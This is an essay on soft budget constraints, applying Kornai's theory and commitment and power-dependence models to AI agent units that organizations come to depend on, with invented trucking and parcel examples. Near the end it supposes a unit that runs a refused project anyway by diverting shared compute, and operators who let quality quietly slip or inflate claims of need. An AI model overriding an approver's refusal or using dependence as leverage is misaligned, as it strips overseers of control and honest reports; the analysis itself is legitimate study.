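# Soft budget constraints and whether approvers can refuse AI units they depend on

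## What a soft budget constraint is and which objection it answers

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it can spend beyond its means and expect somebody else to cover the gap. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term in the 1970s to explain why state-owned firms in his country kept losing money and stayed in operation. Economists later found the same pattern in hospitals, banks, local governments and whole countries. The idea is also relevant to AI units, which are AI agents or teams of agents that do an ongoing job in an organization and use its money, compute (processing time on computer chips) or staff.

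A simple objection to the worry that such units will absorb a growing share of an organization's resources is that they can only ask for more. Every request goes to an approver, the person or body with final authority to grant or deny it. The approver controls the accounts and the compute quota. The unit has no savings of its own and no seat on the board, and turning it down is probably less awkward than turning down a department head. Whether a unit files one request a month or ten thousand, it gets nothing if the approver refuses, so the number of requests shouldn't matter.

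The approver does have the authority to refuse, but whether they will carry out a refusal depends on what they would lose by refusing. A refusal is credible only if the approver would still prefer to carry it out when the request arrives, so someone with complete authority over a budget may have very few credible refusals.

In an invented example, a company delivers building materials with 300 trucks, and an AI unit schedules its logistics. Each night the unit assigns loads, plans routes and books loading docks, and during the day it revises the schedule when a truck breaks down. The finance director, who is the approver, allots it $100,000 of compute a month. By the 21st the unit has spent it all and asks for a $40,000 increment (extra resources on top of what it already has) to reach the end of the month. The company once had twelve human planners and now has two, who can plan about a fifth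 of the routes by hand. They are the company's fallback, meaning whoever or whatever can take over the unit's work at once. The director can deny the request with one click, but most of the trucks would then have no route the next morning.

### What Kornai saw in Hungary

Hungary in the 1970s is a hard test for the objection because the approver, the state, owned the firms and had more authority over them than any finance director has. Kornai (2012) recalled in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say* that the state could decide as it liked whether any firm survived. In a 1968 reform, it had loosened central planning and told firms to earn profits, so losses should have had consequences.

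When a firm in socialist Hungary got into financial trouble, the state usually bailed it out. *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*, by Kornai, lists subsidies, tax concessions, postponed tax bills, rescheduled loans and new loans on easy terms. Between 1976 and 1982, an average of only 26 enterprises a year ceased operating, many of them for non-financial reasons. The low closure rate alone doesn't prove that the state was rescuing firms, since healthy firms survive too. But subsidies stood at 12 percent of GDP before Hungary's move towards a market economy brought them below 3 percent, which suggests that many firms were not healthy.

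Kornai compares the arrangement to an insurance policy that pays for all damage. A manager whose losses the state will absorb has little reason to watch prices and costs, just as a fully insured policyholder has little reason to prevent damage. The people who started an investment risked little if it overran its budget, because the higher authorities would pay the bill.

*Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017) reports that Kornai first presented the concept in lectures at Stockholm University in 1976. He wrote *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the book that made it famous, as a visiting scholar in the same city. The book attributed the rescues to a single cause, paternalism: the state had created its firms and looked after them like children. Kornai later explained that he had censored himself because he wanted the book to appear legally in Hungary and so could not openly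 discuss the Communist Party's monopoly of power. He still thought paternalism was real, but by then he considered it one factor among many.

### Hard and soft

A unit has a soft budget constraint when it can expect someone else to cover the gap if it overspends. Under a hard constraint, it would get no more money and would have to shrink or stop. The concept therefore always involves a supported organization, which may run short, and a supporter, which may pay. In Hungary these were the firm and the state, and in the trucking company they are the AI unit and the finance director.

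In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) tied softness to what people expect. The more likely it seems that outside help will cover excess spending, the softer the constraint. This subjective probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so "hard" and "soft" are the ends of a scale. Because softness depends on expectation, a rescue is not itself a soft budget constraint. Kornai (2014), in a later essay with the same title, argues that single bailouts do not create the syndrome, which develops only once people expect the next bailout.

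Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, followed 42 Hungarian hospitals that were in financial trouble in mid-2002. During that year 36 of them received a bailout, and 19 were still in trouble at the end of it. None closed or merged until 2007, when five did. The government had also run large rescue programs for 38 institutions in 1996 and 30 in 2002, and 16 institutions were in both. The number of hospitals in trouble fell after the first program and then rose again. Kornai thinks hospitals had come to count on rescue and spent accordingly. The figures fit that explanation, but they can't rule out that the state underfunded the same hospitals throughout.

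The trucking company's unit has a soft constraint if it plans its January spending on the assumption that an emergency payment will come on the 21st. One emergency payment in a bad December does not make the constraint soft. Kornai wrote about a manager who expects the payment. With an AI unit, the expectation might be part of the agent's own planning or be held by the employees who set its limits and run it, and the unit overruns its budget in either case.

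### Why supporters pay

If rescues do this much harm, the supporter's behavior needs explaining. Maskin, Kornai and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, distinguish six motives:

- The supporter wants to recover past investment. It has already put money in, and adding a little more may bring back more than walking away would.
- The supporter is paternalistic and cares about the organization for its own sake.
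- The supporter has political reasons. Patients who lose their local hospital are also voters. A Norwegian health minister complained that the Labour Party had deplored soft hospital budgets while in government and attacked him over hospital crises once in opposition (he was of course a rival).
- Managers on the supporter's side want to protect their reputation. In Guriev's model of state-owned firms, the official who supervises a failing firm puts in more public money, because closing the firm would expose his own failure while another year might still save it.
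- The supporter fears spillover damage, such as lost jobs and halted production at firms that had nothing to do with the original trouble.
- The supporter, or someone who decides on its behalf, is corrupt and gets something in return for the rescue.

The motives of recovering past investment and avoiding spillover damage apply best to a unit that others depend on. An approver who cares only about the company's results can have both motives, without feeling anything for the unit or profiting privately from paying.

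Suppose the trucking company has spent two years connecting its unit to the warehouse software and teaching it which building sites can't take a forty-ton truck. The company has a sound reason to pay, because the connections and knowledge are still valuable but can be used only while the unit runs. The money already spent on them is gone whatever happens, and paying merely because of it would be the sunk-cost fallacy. The reason to pay is strong if the unit would otherwise shut down permanently, because the company would have to build everything again with a replacement, but fairly weak if the unit would only pause for nine or ten days and could then pick up where it left off.

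Spillover takes effect faster. On the morning after a refusal, drivers are paid to sit idle in the yard, stock piles up at the docks and construction crews wait for bricks. Almost none of this damage appears in the unit's accounts, which show only a request for $40,000, but the director still has to weigh it. He may have sincerely promised in January that the cap was final, but on the 21st the promise is no longer worth keeping. Economists call this a commitment problem. Guriev describes a version between a bank and its borrower, in which the bank wants to look tough before the loan goes wrong but has reason to refinance afterwards, and the borrower knows it.

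The remaining motives can also occur inside a company. An executive who championed the scheduling unit may protect it to protect himself. But he would do the same for a pet project that nobody used, so his motive is not evidence that the company depends on the unit.

### Where the analogy stops

Kornai described the rescue of loss-makers, but a scheduling unit that runs out of compute may be doing its job very well, and the company may simply have given it too little. Lindbeck (2007), in *János Kornai's Contributions to Economic Analysis*, distinguishes two reasons a principal (the party that assigns the work) might pay again: the agent needs more resources to carry out its task, or the principal cares about the agent's welfare. Lindbeck counts both as soft budget constraints, but only the second is paternalism, and the usual AI case looks much more like the first.

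The difference matters for judging the payment, but it is hard to see when the director has to decide. If orders rose by 40 percent in the month the unit overspent, the budget was too small and he should pay. Suppose instead that orders were flat and the unit tested forty versions of every route where five would have done. Only this case resembles Kornai's Hungary, but paying is still cheaper than leaving the trucks idle. On the 21st the director faces the same request and the same yard full of trucks in both cases, so he cannot tell from the cost of refusing which one he is in.

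So a payment to a unit that others depend on is not always a failure of discipline. Kornai rejected as primitive the rule that hard constraints are good and soft ones bad. He cites work by Karen Eggleston and Yu-Chu Shen, who found that hospitals under softer constraints cost more but could more easily offer expensive, higher-quality care. He advised judging each rescue on its circumstances and accepting that any rescue does some harm to financial discipline.

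Dependence is only one reason a budget constraint may be soft. In the hospital study, Kornai gives two reasons, besides past bailouts, why an organization might count on rescue. It may have a monopoly that makes its work indispensable, or it may have friends who control the money. He cites Bordignon and Turati's econometric study of Italian public hospitals, which found that political alignment had a significant softening effect. A unit can thus have a soft constraint without being needed by anyone, and a unit that everyone needs may stay within its budget for years.

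A unit is "indispensable" here if the approver would rather pay what it asks for than lose it. How indispensable a unit is can change over time. The scheduling unit was easy to refuse while the company still had twelve planners, and it would be easy to refuse again if a competing system could take over by the next morning. The size and kind of the request also matter. If the unit had asked for $40,000 in the first week to try out a new forecasting method, a refusal would have left the trucks running and cost the company very little.

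Kornai makes the same point about hospitals. The closer a hospital is to being the only one in its region or specialty, the better its chances of rescue. The threat of closure has force only where another hospital can take the patients. Kornai argues this from observation and does not measure it. He concludes that it is self-defeating for a government to merge hospitals into a few large ones while announcing financial rigor. The trucking company did something similar when it let ten of its twelve planners go and kept the $100,000 cap.

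## Why an approver pays after promising to refuse

A finance director may announce a final cap in January and then pay above it on the 21st. Economists began to model this situation as a game in the 1980s. In *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, Schaffer (1989) described a game between the manager of a firm and the central authority that funds it. The manager moves first and decides whether to make an effort. If he does, the firm produces its output without help. If he doesn't, the center has to either pay for a rescue or go without the output.

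Suppose the output is worth 10 to the center, a rescue costs 6, and avoiding the effort is worth 1 to the manager. Once the manager has slacked off, the center ends up with 4 if it pays for the rescue and 0 if it refuses, so it pays. The manager can predict this, so he doesn't make the effort, and the center gets 4 instead of the 10 it could have had if he had made it.

The center would like to promise that it will refuse. If the manager believed the promise, he would work, and the center would never have to refuse. But he can see that when the center decides, it will get 4 by paying and 0 by refusing. Similarly, the people who run the trucking company's scheduling unit might be able to cut its compute bill with two weeks of tedious work on the software, but they have little reason to do so if the director will pay the bill anyway.

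This explains why a funder rescues a firm whose output it already needs, but not why a careful funder would back a bad project in the first place. Maskin and Xu (2001) point out in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* that the early models, including Schaffer's, also did not show why centralized economies had more trouble committing than decentralized ones.

### A bad project that looks like a good one

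Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offered an answer to both questions. They wrote about a bank and an entrepreneur, who correspond here to the approver and the unit. Events happen in this order:

1. The entrepreneur asks for money for a project. She knows whether it is good or poor, and the bank can't tell. A good project needs one round of funding and a poor one needs two.
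2. The bank funds the first round, provided that it expects to make money on the mix of good and poor projects.
3. The bank discovers which kind it has funded. A good project is complete and earns its return. A poor one is half-finished and has earned nothing.
4. If the project is poor, the bank either stops it or pays for the second round.

Dewatripont and Maskin give the bank all the bargaining power. It makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and collects the whole visible return. The entrepreneur has no money of her own and gets only private benefits, such as perks, experience, reputation or whatever she can divert to herself. The objection that an AI unit can only ask describes nearly the same situation, yet in their model the bank still pays twice for poor projects.

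The return on a completed poor project is uncertain, and the bank can improve the odds by supervising the work. Supervision takes effort, so the bank supervises until the cost of a little more would equal the return it adds. R is the expected return minus the cost of that effort. Each round of funding costs 1. When the second request arrives, the bank gets R − 1 by paying and nothing by stopping, so it pays whenever R is greater than 1. But a poor project needs 2 in total, so it was worth starting only if R is greater than 2. If R is 1.5, the bank should not have started the project but should still finish it, because the first 1 is already spent.

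*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines a soft budget constraint by this gap. An enterprise has one when it can extract more money afterwards than the funder would have considered efficient beforehand. Kornai defines it by what the enterprise expects, but the two definitions are equivalent in this model because the entrepreneur can foresee the payment.

Dewatripont and Maskin call softness the "normal" state of affairs. They think hardness needs explaining, and most of their paper argues that splitting the capital between two banks can produce it.

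### Ten million spent and ten million requested

Suppose the team behind the trucking company's AI unit proposes a new system that would handle purchasing as well as routes. The team says it needs $10 million, and the finance director approves. A year later the money is gone, nothing works yet, and the team asks for another $10 million. The finished system would be worth $15 million to the company. If the director stops now, he can salvage equipment and reusable software worth $2 million.

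Paying another $10 million gets him a $15 million system, a gain of $5 million from this point on, while stopping gets him $2 million. So he pays, although the company will have spent $20 million on a $15 million system and lost $5 million overall.

The two decisions follow different rules:

- **Pay now** if the finished value minus the second payment is more than the salvage. Here 15 − 10 is 5, which is more than 2.
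- **Start at all** only if the finished value minus the second payment is more than the first payment. Here 5 is less than 10.

Both rules use the same $5 million. When the director decides whether to pay, he compares it with what he can still get back, and when he decides whether to start, he compares it with what he has to put in. The gap between the rules is therefore the money already spent minus whatever he can recover, which is $8 million in this case. (In the basic model the bank recovers nothing, so the gap is the entire first payment.) If a system's finished value falls in this gap, between $12 million and $20 million, he would finish it even though he would regret having started it.

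Suppose the team's members gain $3 million in pay, promotions and later budgets if the project is finished, and lose $1 million in wasted work and embarrassment if it is stopped halfway. The people who run an AI agent plainly have something to gain from finishing, whether or not the agent itself does.

| What happens to the poor project | Director, whole project ($ million) | Team ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
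| The team never submits it | 0 | 0 |
| The director funds it, then stops it | −8 | −1 |
| The director funds it, then pays again | −5 | +3 |

The director prefers the outcome in the top row, but once he knows the project is poor, he can choose only between the other two.

### How likely a rescue has to be

A team that knows its project is poor will submit it if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. Let q be the chance that the director pays the second time. The team gains 3 if the director pays and loses 1 if the director refuses, so its expected gain is 3q and its expected loss is 1 − q. The gain is greater when q is above one quarter.

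So a director who refuses two of every three such requests still attracts poor projects, despite his reputation for being strict, because a one-in-three chance of rescue is above the threshold. To keep poor projects away, he would have to refuse more than three of every four requests, and the teams would have to know that he does.

In general, the threshold is the team's loss from being stopped divided by the sum of that loss and its gain from finishing. If the loss and the gain were both $3 million, the team would need an even chance of rescue. If the loss were $1 million and the gain $9 million, one chance in ten would be enough. Dewatripont and Maskin treat the extreme cases separately. If the entrepreneur is better off with a stopped project than with no project, the threat to stop doesn't deter her. If she loses even when a poor project is completed, she never submits one, so the bank's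 problem doesn't arise.

In their model the bank's choice is predictable, so a rescue is either certain or ruled out. Real teams have to guess, because they may not know the salvage value or who will be finance director next year. Their estimate of the chance of rescue is the subjective probability that Kornai used to measure how soft a constraint is, and here it determines which projects the approver sees.

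A careful approver may still fund the first round. Suppose there are 100 possible projects, and that each of the 70 good ones costs $10 million and returns $14 million. If only the good ones were proposed, the director would gain $280 million. When the 30 poor ones are proposed too, he loses $5 million on each of them and keeps $130 million. That is still better than funding nothing, so he keeps approving projects, knowing that some are bad. If fewer than five in nine were good, he would lose money on average and do better to close the program. The good teams would then get nothing, because he could not credibly refuse a second payment to the poor ones.

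### Why this is not the sunk-cost fallacy

The director's calculation leaves out the $10 million already spent, so he is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. If the first round had cost $1 million or $50 million, he would still pay, because paying would still bring him $5 million and stopping $2 million. If the finished system were worth only $11 million, someone trying to justify the first $10 million would carry on, but the director would stop, because paying would bring him $1 million and stopping $2 million.

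The problem is hard to fix with training because the director reasons correctly. A course on sunk costs would help an approver who can't bear to write off a loss, but not the director, who has already written it off. An approver who reasoned less well and refused out of spite would give up $3 million on this request, but he might save much more than that if every team knew he was spiteful.

Announcing "no rescues" doesn't solve the problem either. When the request comes, the system is still worth $15 million, finishing it costs $10 million and the salvage is worth $2 million. Finishing therefore nets $5 million, compared with $2 million for refusing, and the team can work this out as well as the approver can.

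A signed agreement has the same weakness if only its signers can enforce it. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the bank and the entrepreneur can renegotiate any promise not to refinance, and at the second request both prefer to cancel it. In the example, the director gains $3 million by canceling and the team gains $4 million.

Punishment can fail in much the same way. Dewatripont and Maskin note that threatening to jail entrepreneurs who bring in poor projects may not be very credible if the bank needs them to complete the work. They also consider paying entrepreneurs to withdraw. After approving the project but before spending anything, the director could offer $3.1 million to any team that gives the money back. A team with a poor project would accept, since finishing is worth only $3 million to it. A team with a good project would decline if it stood to gain more than the fee. The director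 would lose $3.1 million instead of $5 million. However, some projects are so hopeless that a bank would normally spot them before spending the money, and offering a fee for withdrawing would defeat that screening.

An announcement can work if breaking it is expensive. If paying this team would encourage others to submit poor projects that cost the company more than $3 million, the director should refuse. Maskin admits that a reputation for toughness might be enough to keep bad projects away, and that its failure to do so is an unexplained assumption in the models. I think a theory of company budgets needs to explain that failure.

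A finance director deals with the same teams year after year, so he has more chances to build such a reputation than a bank that meets each entrepreneur once.

### Damage outside the project

So far a refusal has affected only the project itself. Now suppose the company's warehouses have begun to rely on the half-built purchasing system, and stopping the project would cost $4 million in late deliveries and rework. The director still gains $5 million by paying. If he stops the project, he loses $2 million, because the $4 million in damage exceeds the $2 million in salvage. His advantage from paying has grown from $3 million to $7 million.

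He will also finish worse projects. Without the damage, he would finish the system only if it were worth more than $12 million. With the damage, he would finish it if it were worth more than $8 million. If the finished system were worth $9 million, he would be right to pay $10 million to finish it, because he would lose $1 million by finishing and $2 million by stopping. The damage does not make the project more worth starting, because the warehouses would not have depended on a system that was never begun. The range of values at which he would regret starting the project but still finish it therefore widens from $12–20 million to $8–20 million.

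An approver who cares about other people is more willing to pay for the same reason. Dewatripont and Maskin find that a central authority refinances even more readily if it counts the entrepreneur's benefits as well as its own profit. Maskin and Xu get the same result for a government that also cares about employment. If the director in the original example, without the warehouse damage, gave the team's interests the same weight as the company's, he would compare 8 with 1 instead of 5 with 2.

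A supplier can exploit this concern. Maskin describes a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopolist can make a cost-cutting investment. It earns a profit if it invests and runs at a loss if it doesn't, but the government is willing to subsidize the loss-making firm because the public is better off if it keeps producing. In an invented example, the monopolist earns 3 if it invests and loses 2 if it doesn't, while its production is worth 12 to society. If it doesn't invest and can bargain for a subsidy of 6, half of that value, it ends up with 4, so it is better off staying inefficient. Like Schaffer's manager, it profits from being in trouble, but it can do this only if the public depends on its product.

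Shared authority can soften a budget even when the approver alone would refuse. In a model by David Li, which Maskin also describes, refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the entrepreneur wants it. In the version of the trucking company example where the finished system is worth only $11 million, the director would be $1 million better off stopping. But if the team could insist on continuing, he would have to offer it $4 million to give up, so letting it finish would cost him less.

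### Approvers who never meant to refuse

All of these approvers would have preferred, in advance, to refuse. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) describes politicians who want the waste. A politician benefits when a state firm hires people it doesn't need, because they or their union will support him. To get the firm to hire them, he subsidizes it from the treasury. The finance ministry and taxpayers may object, but the subsidy generally costs him less than its face value because he is spending the public's money.

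Suppose the unneeded workers' wages total $20 million a year and the treasury pays them. If the workers' support is worth $15 million to the politician and the objections do him harm equivalent to $8 million, he gains the equivalent of $7 million. He has no commitment problem because he never wanted to refuse, and would make this deal either before or after the firm ran out of money.

*A Theory of Privatisation* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1996) uses this idea to explain why selling state firms can make them more efficient. A politician can waste a state firm's profits fairly quietly, but to keep a private firm inefficient he has to subsidize it, which is harder to sustain politically. Maskin simplifies an earlier model by the same three economists. Suppose a wasteful policy lowers a firm's profit by $10 million and the manager has to agree to it. He needs $1 million in compensation if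 the state owns 90 percent of the profits, and $9 million if it owns 10 percent. The government bears the full $10 million either way, partly as lost profit and partly as compensation, so ownership matters only if a dollar of compensation costs the government more than a dollar. That condition is hard to reconcile with Shleifer and Vishny's assumption that subsidies usually cost politicians less than their face value.

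Maskin and Xu think the commitment theory can include many political explanations. If a bankruptcy would cause unrest or lose votes, refusing becomes worse for the approver. This reasoning fits a minister who wishes the firm had never received the money, but not one who funded the firm to create the jobs.

The theories differ, then, in what the approver wanted before spending anything. Shleifer and Vishny argue that a benevolent politician would not finance an investment he knew to be bad. They point to Britain's coal mines, where politicians failed to close pits that were well known to be inefficient. But the mines are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that inherits a pit did not choose to open it, and closing it may put a whole town out of work. So even a minister with no interest in the miners' votes might keep paying and regret it.

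In their more telling example, some governments in French-speaking Africa gave managers of state firms incentive contracts, but often abandoned the contracts when the managers began to lay people off. These governments broke their promises when the firms showed signs of recovering, whereas an approver with a commitment problem breaks a promise when the firm gets into trouble and becomes harder to refuse.

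Shleifer and Vishny accept that hidden information is a plausible explanation for new and uncertain projects, such as research and development. The trucking company's purchasing system was such a project, since the director could not have known how it would turn out. The scheduling unit's monthly compute bill is different once he has three years of records. If he knows that the unit tests forty versions of every route where five would do, and still approves the same budget each January, poor information can't be why he pays.

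The approver could still have a commitment problem, because the trucks need a schedule whether or not the unit is wasteful. One test would be to offer him, in January, a spending cap that he can't lift later. An executive who enjoys having a large AI team would turn it down, but so might an honest director who worries that orders will jump by 40 percent. Watching what happens after the executive who championed the unit leaves would be more informative. If the extra payments were for his benefit, his successor can end them with little disruption, but if the company depends on the unit, the trucks will sit idle when the successor refuses to pay.

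## What a refusal costs and when a unit counts as indispensable

Anyone who takes over from the trucking company's finance director will want to know what an idle yard costs before refusing the scheduling unit its money. Four numbers give a rough estimate:

> cost of refusal = (daily value of the dependent work × share that no fallback covers × days to replace the unit) + cost of switching

The formula is meant for working through examples and is not an established measure. A refusal is credible when the request is larger than the formula's result, and the unit is indispensable for any smaller request.

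Suppose each idle truck costs the company $400 a day in lost profit, late penalties and driver's wages, or $120,000 a day for 300 trucks. The two remaining planners can cover a fifth of the routes, which reduces the loss to $96,000 a day. The unit would be out for ten days, until next month's allotment restarts it, and the company would not have to switch to a replacement. Refusing the $40,000 request would therefore cost $960,000, with losses passing $40,000 in less than half a day.

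The cost of refusing a unit depends heavily on how long it takes to replace. Suppose a larger company, a parcel carrier, has an AI unit that sorts parcels, assigns them to vans and deals with missed deliveries. The work that depends on it is worth $2 million a day. An old routing program and the depot staff could cover 60 percent of that work immediately. Replacing the unit would take 30 days, and new contracts, testing and retraining would cost $3 million. Losing the other 40 percent of the work for 30 days would cost $24 million (2 × 0.4 × 30), so refusal would cost $27 million in total. If another system could take over in five days at the same switching cost, the total would be $7 million.

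So the carrier's approver would approve a $10 million request if replacing the unit takes 30 days and refuse it if replacement takes five. The unit's performance and the approver's authority are the same in both cases. The table gives the cost of refusal, in millions of dollars, for other combinations.

| Share no fallback covers | 5 days to replace | 15 days to replace | 30 days to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
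| 20% | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 40% | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| 80% | 11 | 27 | 51 |

Halving the uncovered share lowers the cost of a refusal by the same amount as halving the replacement time, because the formula multiplies the two. Neither change can bring the cost below the $3 million for switching.

The daily value is easy to exaggerate, and the people who run a unit have an interest in doing so. It should be what the company loses when the work stops, not what the work brings in. If the carrier takes in $2 million a day but saves $1 million in fuel and wages when the vans stay in the depot, it loses only $1 million a day. The loss is smaller if the parcels are delivered late than if they never arrive.

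The fallback may also improve with use. Depot staff who haven't planned a route in two years will be slow on the first morning and faster by the second week. If the uncovered share fell steadily from 40 percent to zero over the 30 days, it would average 20 percent, and the refusal would cost $15 million. (It could also go the other way, if the staff were working double shifts and began to quit.)

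Finally, the decision depends on whether the unit requests the money once or every month. A single payment of $2 million is far below $27 million, but an extra $2 million every month would pass that total in the fourteenth month. An approver who expects to need the work for three years should refuse and switch, provided the replacement costs no more to run than the unit does now. But an approver whose bonus depends on this year's results would pay.

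### What makes one party depend on another

The formula draws on *Power-Dependence Relations*, in which Emerson (1962) defined one party's dependence on another. Dependence rises with how much the first party cares about something the second helps it get, and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. The formula includes switching because Emerson also counts the cost of using the alternatives. He left the exact relationship between the two variables open as an empirical question, so the multiplication in the formula is a simplifying assumption.

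Emerson then equates one party's power with the other's dependence. He thought it a mistake to treat power as something a person or group has, because the same person may dominate one relationship and be subservient in the next. The objection that an AI unit can only ask rests on this mistake, because the unit's power over the company comes from the company's need for routes, not from anything the unit owns.

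The unit also depends on the director, since it has no other source of compute. Emerson argues that the two dependences don't cancel out, because two parties who need each other equally can still exert profound control over each other. He also treats power as a potential that shows only when somebody makes an unwelcome demand. An AI unit that has stayed within its budget for three years may therefore be indispensable without the approver having had reason to notice.

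His theory allows four ways to make a lopsided relationship more equal, and the trucking company could try versions of all of them:

- It could want the unit's work less, for example by no longer promising next-morning delivery.
- It could find other ways to get the work done, such as rehiring planners.
- It could give the people who run the unit more reason to value their place in the company. Emerson calls this giving status.
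- It could cut off the unit's alternatives, so that the unit needs the company more.

Unlike an outside supplier with thousands of other customers, an AI unit inside a company has little room left for the last of these, because the approver is already its only source of money.

Emerson distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, which makes a demand less painful to meet but leaves the dependence as it was. Cheaper compute is an example. If prices halve, the scheduling unit's $40,000 request falls to $20,000, which the director will welcome. But the trucks need their routes as much as before, so his threat to refuse the smaller request is even less credible.

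### Maintenance workers, breweries and universities

The best-known case of a unit with far more power than its rank is the maintenance crew of a French tobacco factory, which the sociologist Michel Crozier described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). The factory belonged to a state monopoly, and machine breakdowns were the only serious uncertainty it faced. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines. Nobody else could take over their work at short notice or judge how long a repair should take.

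Hickson, Hinings and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory about departments in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They argued that a department's power depends on a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty for others, how hard it is to replace, and how central it is to the flow of work. Centrality includes both pervasiveness, which is the number of other departments a department deals with, and immediacy, which is how soon the organization's main work stops if the department stops.

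The two sides of centrality, pervasiveness and immediacy, don't always occur together. A finance department deals with everyone, but a factory could run for weeks without a working budget system. A purchasing office may deal with only a few people, yet production halts as soon as the materials run out. In the formula, immediacy raises the loss for each day counted, while pervasiveness by itself adds nothing. An AI unit that answers questions about holiday entitlement for all 5,000 employees is therefore easier to refuse than one that a single loading dock uses every ten minutes.

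Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the project grew out of a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. Five researchers tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same easily understood set of departments. They gathered data by several methods and finished in 22 months of working time. In 1974, Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the results for seven manufacturing firms. The factors were closely related to power only in combination. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, difficulty of substitution and pervasiveness.

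Seven firms is a small sample, but the ranking suggests that the formula obscures the importance of coping with uncertainty. The formula has no separate term for it, although it affects both the fallback and the time needed to replace the unit. The trucking company's two planners can cover a fifth of the routes on a quiet day, but may cover less than a tenth when ten trucks break down before noon. A director who tests the fallback on a quiet day will therefore underestimate the cost of a refusal on a bad day, when requests for emergency money are more likely.

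Later studies give the theory weaker support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. The answers partly supported a modified version, in which a department's control over what others need changes how strongly the remaining factors are related to its power. Lachman (1989) measured the factors twice, two years apart, and they correlated with power both times. But once he accounted for a department's earlier power, changes in the factors did not predict its later power. He suggested that being central and hard to replace might be signs of power rather than its source.

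If Lachman is right, powerful people create part of the loss that a refusal would cause. An influential executive can get a favored AI unit connected to the warehouse, the accounts and the customer service desk, and a year later the unit is hard to remove. The approver faces the same loss whether the influence or the dependence came first. But the result also means that a unit may keep its influence after a good replacement has appeared, because nobody has reassessed the loss from refusing it.

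In a 1974 study of the University of Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer found that budget allocations followed departments' power more closely than their workload, national rank or number of faculty. The most powerful departments were those that brought in outside grants and contracts. This is a correlation at one university, and a department that wins grants may deserve a larger budget regardless of its power.

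Astley and Zajac (1990) argue in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* that a department's power comes from how the division of labor links everyone's work, rather than from what it trades with any one other department. Their findings support this, and their account fits the trucking company better than Emerson's, which is based on pairs. The director gets very little directly from the scheduling unit. His losses arise in the yard and at the docks, so the daily value has to include the unit's effects on work throughout the company.

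Following the work also guards against double counting. Suppose one AI unit sorts the carrier's parcels and another assigns them to vans. If either stops, the same $2 million of parcels is held up each day. Each team can truthfully report that $2 million a day depends on its unit, but the carrier would lose at most $2 million a day even if both units stopped.

### Needing the unit and needing its next increment

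The calculation so far compares the request with the loss of the whole unit. This is often the wrong comparison, because a unit that is refused more resources normally carries on with what it already has. A company may be unable to do without its AI unit and still have no use for the next increase in the unit's resources.

The carrier's dependent work is worth $60 million in a 30-day month. Suppose the unit asks for another $2 million a month to check addresses more thoroughly. If the checks prevent a 5 percent loss, they save $3 million, and the approver should pay. If they prevent only a 2 percent loss, they save $1.2 million, and refusing leaves the carrier $800,000 better off. The checks break even if they prevent a loss of 3⅓ percent. The $27 million is irrelevant here because the unit keeps sorting parcels either way.

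Each increment of funding also tends to be worth less than the one before. If the first $2 million prevents a 5 percent loss, the second might prevent 3 percent and the third 1 percent. The approver would pay for the first and refuse the others. Both refusals are easy because they save money immediately. When an approver can judge requests one at a time, even a unit that the whole company depends on has a fairly hard budget constraint.

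This is a serious objection to the idea that dependence makes refusal impossible, and I think it is correct for many ordinary requests. It fails when refusing the increment also puts the existing work at risk.

#### When the unit cannot run on less

Some work has a minimum scale. If the carrier's compute supplier raises its prices by $2 million a month and the unit already uses only the compute it needs, refusing the extra money stops the unit. The approver is then choosing between a cost of $2 million and a cost of $27 million.

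Whether a unit can run on less may depend on when it asks for more money. The scheduling unit spent $5,000 a day for 20 days and then had nothing. If the director had checked the accounts on the morning of the 5th, he would have found $80,000 left for 26 days, or a little over $3,000 a day. The unit could probably have managed on that by testing fewer versions of each route. More money on the 5th would only have added to a service that was already running, so he could have refused it with little harm. By the 21st, refusing the same $40,000 would have left him with no routes at all.

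#### When the unit can let other work slip

Suppose the carrier's unit requests the $2 million for an experimental forecasting project that would save $1.2 million. The approver should refuse the project on its merits. But the unit draws on one pool of compute for everything, and after the refusal it runs the project anyway and uses less compute for sorting. If a tenth of the dependent work suffers, the carrier loses $6 million a month, which is more than the $2 million the approver refused to spend.

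Under Emerson's definition, power can extend beyond the matter in which one party depends on the other, so a company that needs a unit for sorting may end up paying for its forecasts too. This can happen without anyone making a threat, because the team may sincerely believe that the project matters more, or the agent may be pursuing goals that nobody ranked.

The approver could replace the unit, but that would cost $27 million, as much as four and a half months of poor service. If replacement took only five days and cost $7 million, he would recover the money in little more than a month, and the team would have to take the possibility of replacement seriously.

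A complete stoppage is usually a less credible threat than a slight decline. The people who run the unit would probably lose their jobs once the carrier had recovered, so the threat has a commitment problem of its own. Letting quality slip by a few percent is much safer for them, because parcels are late for many reasons and the approver may never find out what caused the delays.

#### When only the unit knows what it needs

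The approver in these examples knows whether the increment prevents a 2 percent loss or a 5 percent loss. In practice, the unit often supplies both that figure and the claim that it can't run on less.

Even a small chance that a refusal will stop the unit is enough to change the approver's decision. Suppose he believes that refusing $2 million has a 10 percent chance of stopping the unit, which would cost $27 million, and a 90 percent chance of costing only the $1.2 million of avoidable losses. The expected cost of refusing is $2.7 million plus $1.08 million, or $3.78 million. That is more than the $2 million requested, so he pays. He would pay whenever he put the chance of a stoppage above about 3 percent. If replacement took five days instead of 30, that threshold would rise to nearly 14 percent.

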